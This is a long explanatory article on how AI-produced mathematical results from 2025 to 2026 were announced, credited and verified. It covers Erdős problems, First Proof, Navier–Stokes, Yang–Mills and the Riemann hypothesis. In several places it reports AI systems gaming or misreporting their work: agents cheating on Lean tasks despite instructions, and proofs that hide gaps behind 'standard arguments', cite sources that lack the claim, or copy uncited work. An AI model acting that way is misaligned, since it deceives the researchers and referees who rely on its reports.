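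In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had dealt with ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then posted that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to The Decoder, other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

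Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), he explained that "open" on the site means only that he does not know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found such papers. Weil deleted the post.

The solutions were real, but other people had already published them. Weil's wording, unlike Sellke's, did not allow for this. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. That is harsher than Bloom's account, and finding forgotten papers is useful. Checking the proofs, whether by a referee or a program like Lean, would not have caught Weil's mistake, because it was about who had solved the problems first.

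Others soon made the same mistake. On Christmas morning Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a solution to what he and his friend Liam Price believed was the first Erdős problem solved by an AI alone. Within hours a user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 problems that the site listed as open. Its model had solved four and found old solutions to nine more.

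Barreto and Price did solve another problem that January, and nobody found an earlier solution. Price could not judge the proofs that chatbots gave him, so he asked a fresh copy of the chatbot to check each one, and Barreto helped him find mathematicians to read the results. Other users had no such readers. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people were posting AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human had read or would ever read.

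### First Proof, February to October 2026

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research as a test in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). To keep solvers from finding existing solutions, they chose questions whose answers they had proved but never put online or mentioned in a talk. Each proof took about five pages or fewer. They first posted the answers in encrypted form, then released them on 13 February. They did not grade attempts, partly because a question can have several correct proofs and a human expert has to judge each one.

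OpenAI tried all ten First Proof questions with an internal model that was still in training, and shared its attempts at midnight Pacific time at the start of 14 February. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that, based on feedback from experts, at least five of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had also thought its answer to the second question, on representation theory, was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis.

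This was a good result for the model, but a poor test of what it could do alone. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand steps after experts had commented, and chose the best of several attempts at some questions. The company conceded that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. Other entrants had also mixed human and machine work. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and one of the organisers, asked in Scientific American how anyone could judge how much of the work came from each.

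The organisers ran every system themselves in the second round. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems with human proofs of at most eight pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. OpenAI, the only company to take part, entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and three university teams entered programs built around publicly available models. Thirty specialists refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written which. Two or three referees read each solution, most of them during a two-day meeting at Harvard in June.

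A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. When referees were unsure about an error, the organisers asked whether they would trust a specialist to fix it without wanting to see the correction. This question gives a usable definition of a repairable gap, a term mathematicians use loosely.

At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. No system made real progress on the fourth problem, which was in geometry. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got four or five right and the best system got six or seven. ChatGPT's answers cost $117 in all. The best system, ProofCouncil, came from a team based mainly in Zurich and Aarhus and used the same model, with other models as advisers. Running it cost $3,186, including $951 for its failed attempt at the fourth problem.

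In the flawed solutions, the systems often wrote out routine steps at length but gave little detail on the hardest ones, saying that a claim followed from "standard arguments" or citing papers that did not contain it. One solution to the third problem relied on a lemma that the referees could not find in the cited source. They also constructed a counterexample to it. Another system tried to prove the opposite of the right answer to the first problem.

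Some of the solutions that passed would have got a human author into trouble. The second problem was a variation on a theorem about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had recently published. One system adapted parts of Schwartz's paper line by line, down to the labels on the diagrams, without citing it. Its solution passed because the organisers had told referees not to fail correct mathematics for poor citations. In an account by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford said a main finding of the round was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

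The systems improved quickly. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results of a third round, which the organisers released on 14 October. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten new problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and the other three systems solved four, three and none.

### The unit-distance conjecture, May 2026

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős rescaled a grid so that as many pairs as possible were one unit apart, and got roughly

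n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards 0 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts believed him.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model, which it had tried on a collection of Erdős problems, had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture (OpenAI, 2026). The model showed that, for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points in the plane with at least n^(1+δ) unit distances. OpenAI released the proof, an abridged record of the model's reasoning, and a companion paper by nine outside mathematicians.

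The companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), explains that Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi in which a and b are whole. In this system the prime 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies exactly one unit from zero, so adding it to any point gives another point one unit away. Erdős got more such numbers by using more primes.

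OpenAI's model kept the list of primes fixed and used an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems, in which those primes split into more and more factors. For a system of size f, the construction gives at most Bᶠ points and at least ½Aᶠ unit distances, where A and B do not depend on f. When A is larger than B, the number of unit distances grows at least as fast as the number of points raised to the power log A / log B, which is greater than 1. Older results, including a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich, guarantee that suitable sequences exist.

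Will Sawin of Princeton, one of the nine, explained why people had missed this. Whichever number system one picks, keeping it fixed and adding more primes gives Erdős's original bound, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample of this general type and given up.

Sellke and his OpenAI colleague Mehtaab Sawhney asked the number theorist Daniel Litt to check the proof. Litt knew the theory of such sequences and soon convinced himself that the proof was right. The nine mathematicians then wrote out a complete proof of their own. Sawin found that one prime was enough, where the model's proof had used several. Their simplest example gives an exponent only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1, but Sawin later raised the exponent to about 1.014.

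The experts OpenAI invited to do the checking signed their names and published the argument, so any number theorist could check it without trusting them or the company. Otherwise, OpenAI's choice of experts might have raised the same worries as the journal board in Kyoto that accepted Mochizuki's papers. One of the experts was Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI's claim seven months earlier.

Timothy Gowers wrote in the companion paper that he would have recommended the result to the Annals without hesitation if its editors had asked for a quick opinion, but that he lacked the background to assess the proof in detail. His praise is therefore evidence of the result's importance, like the early opinions that leading journals collect. The evidence that the proof is correct comes from the people who worked through the algebra.

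Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, raised two objections that do not affect the proof's validity. The announcement did not show how often AI systems had claimed proofs and been wrong, and the model's paper did not cite closely related work. A human author might not have known of that work, but a model has in some sense seen all of it.

Other mathematicians quickly used the ideas. Quanta Magazine reports that Bloom and three colleagues applied related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture, which concerns how few distinct sums and products a set of numbers can have at the same time. The unit distance problem is still not fully solved. In *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*, Senger (2026) notes the remaining gap between Sawin's exponent of 1.014 and the best upper bound, 4/3.

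### The Jacobian conjecture, July 2026

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. The map can be undone near any point where the determinant is not zero. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether a polynomial map can always be undone as a whole if its determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere. Stephen Smale included the question in his 1998 list of 18 major problems for the next century.

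On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who later announced the Riemann and abc proofs, posted on X that the conjecture was false. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports that he had used Claude Fable 5, which worked on the problem during the football World Cup final. The post had no paper attached. It gave a map that sends each point (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

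```
f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

Anyone can check that the map sends (1, −1, 5), (0, 2, −16) and (−1, 2, 8) to the same point, (0, 2, 0), so it has no inverse. At (1, −1, 5), xy is −1, so 1 + xy is 0 and 4 + 3xy is 1. That gives f₁ = 0, f₂ = −1 + 0 + 3 = 2 and f₃ = 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. At (0, 2, −16), xy is 0, so f₁ = −16 + 4 × 4 = 0, f₂ = 2 and f₃ = 0. The third point can be checked the same way.

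The other half of the check is the determinant, which combines nine rates of change, one for each coordinate with respect to each variable. At (1, −1, 5) they are:

| | as x changes | as y changes | as z changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| f₂ | −6 | 4 | 0 |
| f₃ | −7 | −3 | −1 |

Because the last column has only one nonzero entry, the determinant is −1 × (−1 × 4 − 1 × (−6)) = −2. At every point with x = 0, the first row ends in 8y, 1, the second ends in 1, 0, and the third is 2, 0, 0. The determinant is therefore 2 × (8y × 0 − 1 × 1), which is again −2.

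Expanding the determinant with x, y and z left as letters checks its value at every point. Terence Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that a map of this degree could give a polynomial with some 1,300 coefficients besides the constant. Here all of those coefficients are zero, and the determinant is −2. A computer algebra program can do the expansion almost at once, and a patient student can do it by hand.

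Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture had passed a check in Lean before Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) independently confirmed it in Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated 20 July.

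The formula also settles every dimension above three, because a map can leave any extra coordinates unchanged, as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) points out. The two-dimensional case is still open.

Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one could check the example but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story". According to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is affine space* (2026), Andy Jiang posted a geometric explanation, also found with AI, a day after the announcement.

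Tao's version starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors, any of which can serve as the linear polynomial, so three pairs give the same cubic. This is why the map sends three points to the same place. If the linear and quadratic polynomials share no root, one can undo the multiplication locally, because it stays clear which root belongs to which polynomial after a small change to the cubic. Tao then restricts the multiplication to a three-dimensional slice, which turns out to be equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He had no fully satisfying explanation for this equivalence.

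Other researchers have built on the example. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) constructs new maps in four and five dimensions that are not disguised versions of Alpöge's. *Alpöge's counterexample to the JC, Economic Stabilization, and Zhao's Vanishing Conjecture* (De Bondt, 2026) uses Alpöge's example to refute a related conjecture. But Andrew Blumberg, a Columbia mathematician and one of the First Proof organisers, thought that a single counterexample taught mathematicians much less than a proof of the conjecture would have.

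### Why some claims need no referee

A month before Alpöge's post, sixteen mathematicians had published the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorses. It asks researchers to publish AI-assisted results in refereed journals and warns against announcing claims before the community can evaluate them. Alpöge announced his result on social media, but the community could evaluate it immediately. Keller's conjecture covers every polynomial map with a constant nonzero Jacobian determinant, so one exception refutes it. Readers can check the counterexample by computing the determinant and evaluating the map at two points. This check does not depend on where the formula came from, so it does not matter how reliable Claude is or whether Anthropic has an interest in the result.

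The unit-distance result is also a disproof, but readers could not check it with a short calculation, because it concerns infinitely many sets of points. Checking it means following the argument that suitable number systems exist and that A is larger than B in all of them.

A long proof is harder still, because a single bad step can ruin it. If a proof has 300 steps and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 5 per cent. A reader who checks a sample of thirty steps and finds no errors has learned little about the other 270.

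Referees of human work can skip routine steps partly because they trust the author, who would be embarrassed by a mistake and can answer questions about it. Buzzard told Roytburg that language models tend to fill gaps in long arguments with plausible-sounding text, and that a model has no reputation to lose if it is wrong. The First Proof referees found the same problem in proofs of a few pages, and it was worst at the difficult steps.

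Readers of a long AI proof therefore have to read all of it, which takes more time than most experts will give, or ask for a formal version and check that its statement matches the conjecture. Victor Wang, who also co-wrote the companion paper on unit distances, thought the checking had gone smoothly because the whole argument fitted into a few pages. He wrote that people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been somewhat longer. By the autumn, AI laboratories were releasing hundreds of papers.

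## Navier–Stokes, 372 papers and Yang–Mills, September to November 2026

OpenAI first announced its Navier–Stokes proof on a press call on 8 September 2026, when its staff told reporters that an internal model had settled the question, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven prize problems. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* covered the call before OpenAI had released any text. It contrasted OpenAI with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had posted preprints on closely related problems the night before the call, with Lean files that anyone could check.

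OpenAI published a paper of more than 160 pages and a Lean file the same day, so outsiders had to take the company's word for only a few hours. During that time, however, newspapers were already reporting that a Millennium problem had been solved, though no independent mathematician could examine the solution.

### What the proof establishes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

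∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f,  ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any external force, such as gravity. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. Viscosity tends to smooth out the motion. The prize question is whether it always does so, or whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup or singularity.

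Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, which accepts a proof of any one of four statements:

| | In all of three-dimensional space | In a space that repeats periodically |
|---|---|---|
| With no external force, every suitable smooth starting flow stays smooth forever | A | B |
| For some smooth starting flow and smooth force, no smooth solution lasts forever | C | D |

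OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves C and D. For every positive viscosity, its main theorem gives a smooth force that acts only in a bounded region and for a limited time. The fluid starts at rest and moves smoothly until time 1. Its kinetic energy stays bounded, but its highest speed grows without limit as time 1 approaches. No smooth solution can continue past time 1, because it would have to match this flow until then.

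The proof starts by choosing an incompressible flow and defining the force f as the left side of the first equation, evaluated for that flow. Any such flow then solves the equation by definition. It is therefore easy to write down a flow that blows up, but normally the force blows up too. The hard part is to find a flow for which the separate terms on the left side become infinite but cancel so precisely that f stays smooth.

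OpenAI's flow is a spinning column of fluid that shrinks towards a point. If τ is the time left before the blowup, the column's radius is proportional to τ^(1/2) and its height to τ^(1/2 − h), where h is a constant between 0 and 1/100. Fluid spirals inwards and escapes along the axis, and its speed grows like τ^(−1/2 − h). The column's energy is roughly proportional to its volume times the square of the speed, so it shrinks like τ^(1/2 − 3h) and falls to zero. If h is 0.005 and τ shrinks by a factor of a million, the speed rises about 1,070 times while the energy drops to about a thousandth of its earlier value.

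Where the column joins the calmer fluid outside, it leaves an imbalance of momentum in a surrounding ring, and the force needed to correct the imbalance would become infinite. The model filled the ring with small oscillating pulses. A tiny external force starts each pulse, which grows by taking energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid until viscosity damps it. Each pulse also carries momentum across the ring. With the right choice of pulses, these transfers cancel the infinite part of the imbalance, and a series of further corrections leaves a smooth force.

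### Checking the statement

Lean accepted the proof, so readers can know the formal theorem is true without following the pulses and corrections. Someone still has to compare that theorem with Fefferman's text, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* pointed out.

The theorem says that no solution of a certain kind exists, so a definition of "solution" that is too strict would make it easier to prove. If the code mistakenly required the fluid's energy to stay constant, any force that set the fluid moving would rule out a solution, and the theorem would be trivial. A reader also has to confirm that the code requires the force to be smooth at and after the moment of blowup. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already shown by 2023 that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up under a rough force.

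Readers can compare the code with Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, which states all four alternatives in Lean and follows Fefferman's notation. A statement that OpenAI did not write is useful because AI systems sometimes look for shortcuts. The Next Web cites an experiment in which DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 conjectures stated in Lean, and 14 per cent cheated despite being told not to.

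Some specialists had a different worry, that the official problem is not quite the right one. A and C could both be true, since A concerns a fluid with no external force and C allows one. OpenAI's theorem therefore leaves open whether a fluid can blow up without an external force. Scientific American reported that many experts have this version in mind, and that it was unclear whether the method could be extended to it, since the force is crucial.

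The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* went further and treated whether a forced blowup meets the Clay criteria as an open question. It took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of doubt. This is a weak inference. Fefferman's description explicitly allows a force in C and D, and Fefferman told Quanta Magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". OpenAI wrote that it wanted to report on the progress of its models.

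### Who was first

Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent most of a year on the problem, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) dates their breakthrough to 15 August. By 22 August they had a Lean-verified proof that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They kept it private while they worked on a readable account, because Buckmaster considered the first AI-written proof "the most horrendous I have ever read".

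*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives OpenAI's own timeline. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set a new model to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they gave some groups of agents statements A and B, that smooth solutions exist, and gave others C and D, that solutions can break down. After about 50 hours, a group of nearly 100 agents proved that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up with no external force. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra finished the Lean version 17 hours later.

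OpenAI then contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge, who hurried out three papers just before midnight on 7 September. Buckmaster apologised for one of them, saying it "can only be described as AI slop".

Mathematicians usually go by preprint dates to decide who was first. Here the dates settled the main claims to priority. OpenAI acknowledged that the pair were first for the Euler equations with a force. The pair did not claim the full Navier–Stokes result, though they said they had an unverified proof of an easier version. But the dates do not show what each side knew before posting. Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had taken its direction from news of the pair's progress. OpenAI admits that the rumour prompted its effort but denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public.

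The similarity of the two approaches does not prove copying. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said the model had solved the Euler problem in a totally different way, although its Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's. Both sides could have taken that method from published work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who build a flow from infinitely many layers, each driven by a smooth force, though the combined force in their own results was rough. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

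OpenAI seems to have been slow to credit this work. One version of its paper reviews the history of the problem without mentioning Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, but the European Mathematical Society found them in the references two days after the announcement. Preprints are easy to correct, but a reader who opens only the latest version may not see that the credit came late.

### Unpublished drafts and laboratory tools

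Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. He said he got no answer to this question and that he was not accusing anyone. On 8 September OpenAI wrote that it had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

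The next evening OpenAI made a much firmer statement. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, the company told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months" could not have influenced the system in any way, including through training. That period includes the August breakthrough, and so the drafts that mattered most, but not the earlier months of the project. The statement also covers only Buckmaster's prompts. Unlike the theorem, which anyone with a large enough computer can check, OpenAI's two statements cannot be verified from outside the company.

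Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* asks whether researchers can safely use a laboratory's tools for unpublished work when that laboratory can spend millions of dollars competing with them. OpenAI says that it does not train on enterprise customers' data by default and that people with personal accounts can opt out.

Opting out does not protect anyone from a rumour. Mathematicians could once spend several months polishing a proof in private at little risk, but OpenAI went from hearing a rumour to having a proof in less than five days. This gives authors a reason to post papers before they are fit to read. They could instead post a finished proof in encrypted form, as the organisers of First Proof did with their answers, to establish its date without revealing how it works.

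### Reactions from the Clay Institute and the European Mathematical Society

The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (10 September 2026) calls the announcement a milestone in the history of mathematics and stresses that the solution follows a strategy close to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. The society's main worry was that OpenAI had used a model nobody outside the company could use, which the society considered a major problem for open science and equal opportunity. Outsiders can check a Lean file the model wrote, but they cannot use the model on their own problems.

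The Clay Mathematics Institute was more reserved in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (11 September 2026), writing that the problem "has apparently been settled" and that it hoped study of the proof would bring new understanding. It referred readers to its prize rules, which require refereed publication and at least two years of scrutiny, and called the process "deliberately unhurried".

### Hundreds of results in one day

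On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. It said it had fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an analysis published four days later, estimates that each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

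The best-known paper concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Until then, mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a thin, narrowing part of the region with real part between 0 and 1. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich said that if a human had done this, "it would be an instant Fields Medal" (quoted in The Straits Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, 2026). The proof of the full hypothesis superseded this result six weeks later.

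That paper was also among the easiest to trust. It came with a complete Lean proof, which outsiders had replicated by the time of the analysis. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Lean's standard library. The paper on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions was much harder to assess. The problem is whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The argument takes 62 pages and depends on two other new papers from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by then, so a referee would have to judge all three.

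About 42 per cent of the results came with complete Lean proofs, according to Leech and colleagues, though nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Quanta Magazine later put the share with formal proofs at about a third. By either count, most of the results had only written proofs.

Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs (0.8 per cent of the 372 problems) and repaired fourteen (3.8 per cent). If all seventeen were among the roughly 216 problems without a complete Lean proof, about 8 per cent of that group had already been withdrawn or repaired. These figures are minimums, because specialists had not had time to read most of the papers.

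Leech and colleagues consider the repairs normal for research at this level. This is hard to test against ordinary preprints, because human authors often replace a faulty version without announcing it. The closest comparison is with the errors Axiom found while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, which averaged about two in each of the 47 affected papers. But the two rates measure different things, because Axiom's errors surfaced only when software had to follow every step, while the OpenAI count covers errors that somebody noticed in a few days. OpenAI does keep a public list of its withdrawals and repairs. By contrast, nobody publicly objected to Daniel Biss's flawed paper in the Annals for four years.

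OpenAI also disclosed little about failures. It had given its system about 4,000 problems and published results on about 9 per cent of them. Readers did not know how many convincing but wrong proofs the system had produced for the rest, or how OpenAI had filtered them out. Melanie Matchett Wood had made the same complaint about the unit-distance announcement in May. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, so readers could not tell how much help the model had received on the others.

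### What this volume does to refereeing

Refereeing usually takes eight to ten hours per paper, so 722 papers would take about 5,800 to 7,200 hours, or three to four years of full-time work for one person. The real figure would be much higher, since many of these papers are long and difficult and each needs a specialist in its own field. First Proof's second round needed thirty specialists for 39 short solutions, and at that ratio OpenAI's release would need about 555. If the cost estimates are right, checking a result of this kind now takes longer than producing it.

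Editors could not simply apply their usual shortcuts, which depend on trust in a human author. Referees also rely on being able to question the author, as Nick Katz did with Andrew Wiles. For papers by an internal model, somebody at OpenAI would have to answer such questions on hundreds of subjects.

Formal proofs remove most of the work of checking correctness, so journals have good reason to ask for a Lean file with a long AI-written proof. But referees would still have to judge the statement, the exposition and how credit is assigned, and an editor would have to decide whether the paper deserves a specialist's time when hundreds of others are waiting. The Straits Times reported fears that AI could threaten peer review and the value of graduate study.

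OpenAI released the papers in its own public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so they didn't need approval from arXiv's moderators or journal editors. Mathematicians could read and criticise the papers at once, but nobody had a duty to read any particular one. Specialists quickly turned to the zeta function result, which at least four other papers in the release cite. A paper on a less famous problem could go unread for years.

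Within three weeks OpenAI had changed its procedure. On 26 October, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three more discoveries and described OpenAI's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand each result. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) lists their tasks as reading and verifying the proofs, explaining them, checking the credit to earlier work and deciding how to release the material. The groups chose different release strategies, and the physicists held the proof back.

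### The Yang–Mills proof and its committee

*Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on the physicist's blog 4gravitons, recounts that Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down their theory in 1954. Physicists now use theories of this type to describe the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. In 1954, the theory seemed to predict massless charged particles, which do not exist in nature. According to DoNews, Wolfgang Pauli had found similar equations earlier and for that reason did not publish them. Yang and Mills published anyway, partly because they found the theory beautiful.

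*Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, Jaffe and Witten's official description of the Millennium problem, asks for two proofs. The first must show that the quantum version of Yang–Mills theory exists as a precise mathematical object in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. The second must show that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI's model proved that the theory exists, and software checked the proof in Lean. The mass gap was still open in late November.

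David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara, chaired the committee that examined the result. The other members were Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov, Nikita Nekrasov and Arthur Jaffe, who had co-written the official description of the problem. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in a statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, that they were comparing the definitions and theorems in the Lean file with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and checking that the formal proof agreed with the written one. They published their rules of procedure separately and promised a day's notice before any release.

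Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported on 5 November that mathematicians were pressing the committee to publish the withheld proof. The committee hoped to release the Lean version the following week, but the 1,147-page written proof would come later. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reported that by 12 November the committee had affirmed the Lean version but was still withholding the written one.

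The committee found that comparing the statements was the difficult part. Mathematicians define a quantum field theory by a list of required properties. Proving only that something with these properties exists would not be enough, because a theory of particles that never interact also has them. The formal theorem also has to identify the object as Yang–Mills theory. In their fourth statement, of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was initially "a bit too weak" to do this. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's proof passed them.

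Checking the formal statement was harder here than for Navier–Stokes, because Fefferman's text spells out the Navier–Stokes conditions and an independent Lean version already existed. The committee would have missed the weakness if it had checked only that the file compiled and contained no `sorry`. It also concluded that the earlier work the construction builds on "is not properly credited". Other mathematicians had found the same fault in OpenAI's papers on unit distances and Navier–Stokes.

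### An invited committee and a journal's referees

The committee did much of what a journal's referees do, but under different conditions:

| | Journal refereeing | The Yang–Mills committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers? | The journal's editors | OpenAI approached outside experts, who organised the group |
| Does the public know who they are? | Usually not | Yes, all five signed the statements |
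| Who can read the proof during the review? | Anyone, if the author has posted a preprint | At first only OpenAI and the committee |
| What does the public learn? | Normally only that the journal accepted the paper | What the committee checked and what faults it found |
| Who can insist on changes? | The editors, before they publish | Nobody, though the committee can publish its criticism |

OpenAI helped choose the experts, which is an obvious weakness, and Linford's headline calls them "OpenAI-Picked Physicists". But a group that wanted to please the company would hardly have announced that OpenAI's theorem was too weak and its citations inadequate. The members also had reputations to protect, and they signed their findings. A reader learns more from their short statements than from the acceptance of Mochizuki's papers in Kyoto, where the editors kept the referees anonymous and never explained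 how they had answered the objection to Corollary 3.12.

A journal editor can refuse to publish a paper until its author cites the earlier work. The committee could not do this, and by the time the physicists complained publicly that the credit was inadequate, OpenAI had already announced the result.

Secrecy was the committee's larger mistake. Confidential refereeing does little harm in mathematics because specialists can usually read the preprint during the review, but for about a month after OpenAI's announcement they could not read the full Yang–Mills proof. The committee argued that its experience showed the value of checking before release, since the public could then receive the material with an account of what it does and does not establish. It compared this to arXiv's practice of holding submissions for a few days while moderators examine them. The weakness the committee found shows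 that experts needed to examine the formal theorem, but they could have done so with the file public, and others might have found the weakness too. Specialists found the flaw in Vinay Deolalikar's claimed proof that P ≠ NP within days because everyone could read it.

The committee partly conceded the point on 25 November. It wrote that the group that applies a policy of delay should not also set it, and that physicists should discuss the matter openly, preferably under a professional society. Until they had done so, it would not delay any release. That day it published all the remaining material from OpenAI, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it knew of. Its acceptance therefore covers the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, but not the results OpenAI announced at the same time on quantum chromodynamics and the Standard Model, theories that add matter particles and other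 forces.

The committee has also offered to review other people's work on four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory and has received several submissions. Submitters keep control of their papers and can publish them whenever they like. The committee plans to recruit more experts but cannot promise to review every submission.

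## The Riemann hypothesis and abc announcements, November and December 2026

On 20 November 2026, while the Yang–Mills committee was still holding back OpenAI's written proof, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic put a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis online. He had found it with Claude, and he published it as about 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note instead of a paper. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib endorsed the proof the next day. On 7 December he also announced a proof of the abc conjecture, but he released only the statements of the theorems, so outsiders could not check the argument.

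### What Alpöge released

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. A reader who wants to know what Alpöge proved needs only two of the files. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* shows that one file defines four statements and the other proves them, along with Mathlib's own version of the Riemann hypothesis, by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185.

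The extra statements extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are distributed in sequences with a fixed step, such as 1, 5, 9, 13. The archive does not cover the much broader families of functions that mathematicians often include in the "generalized Riemann hypothesis".

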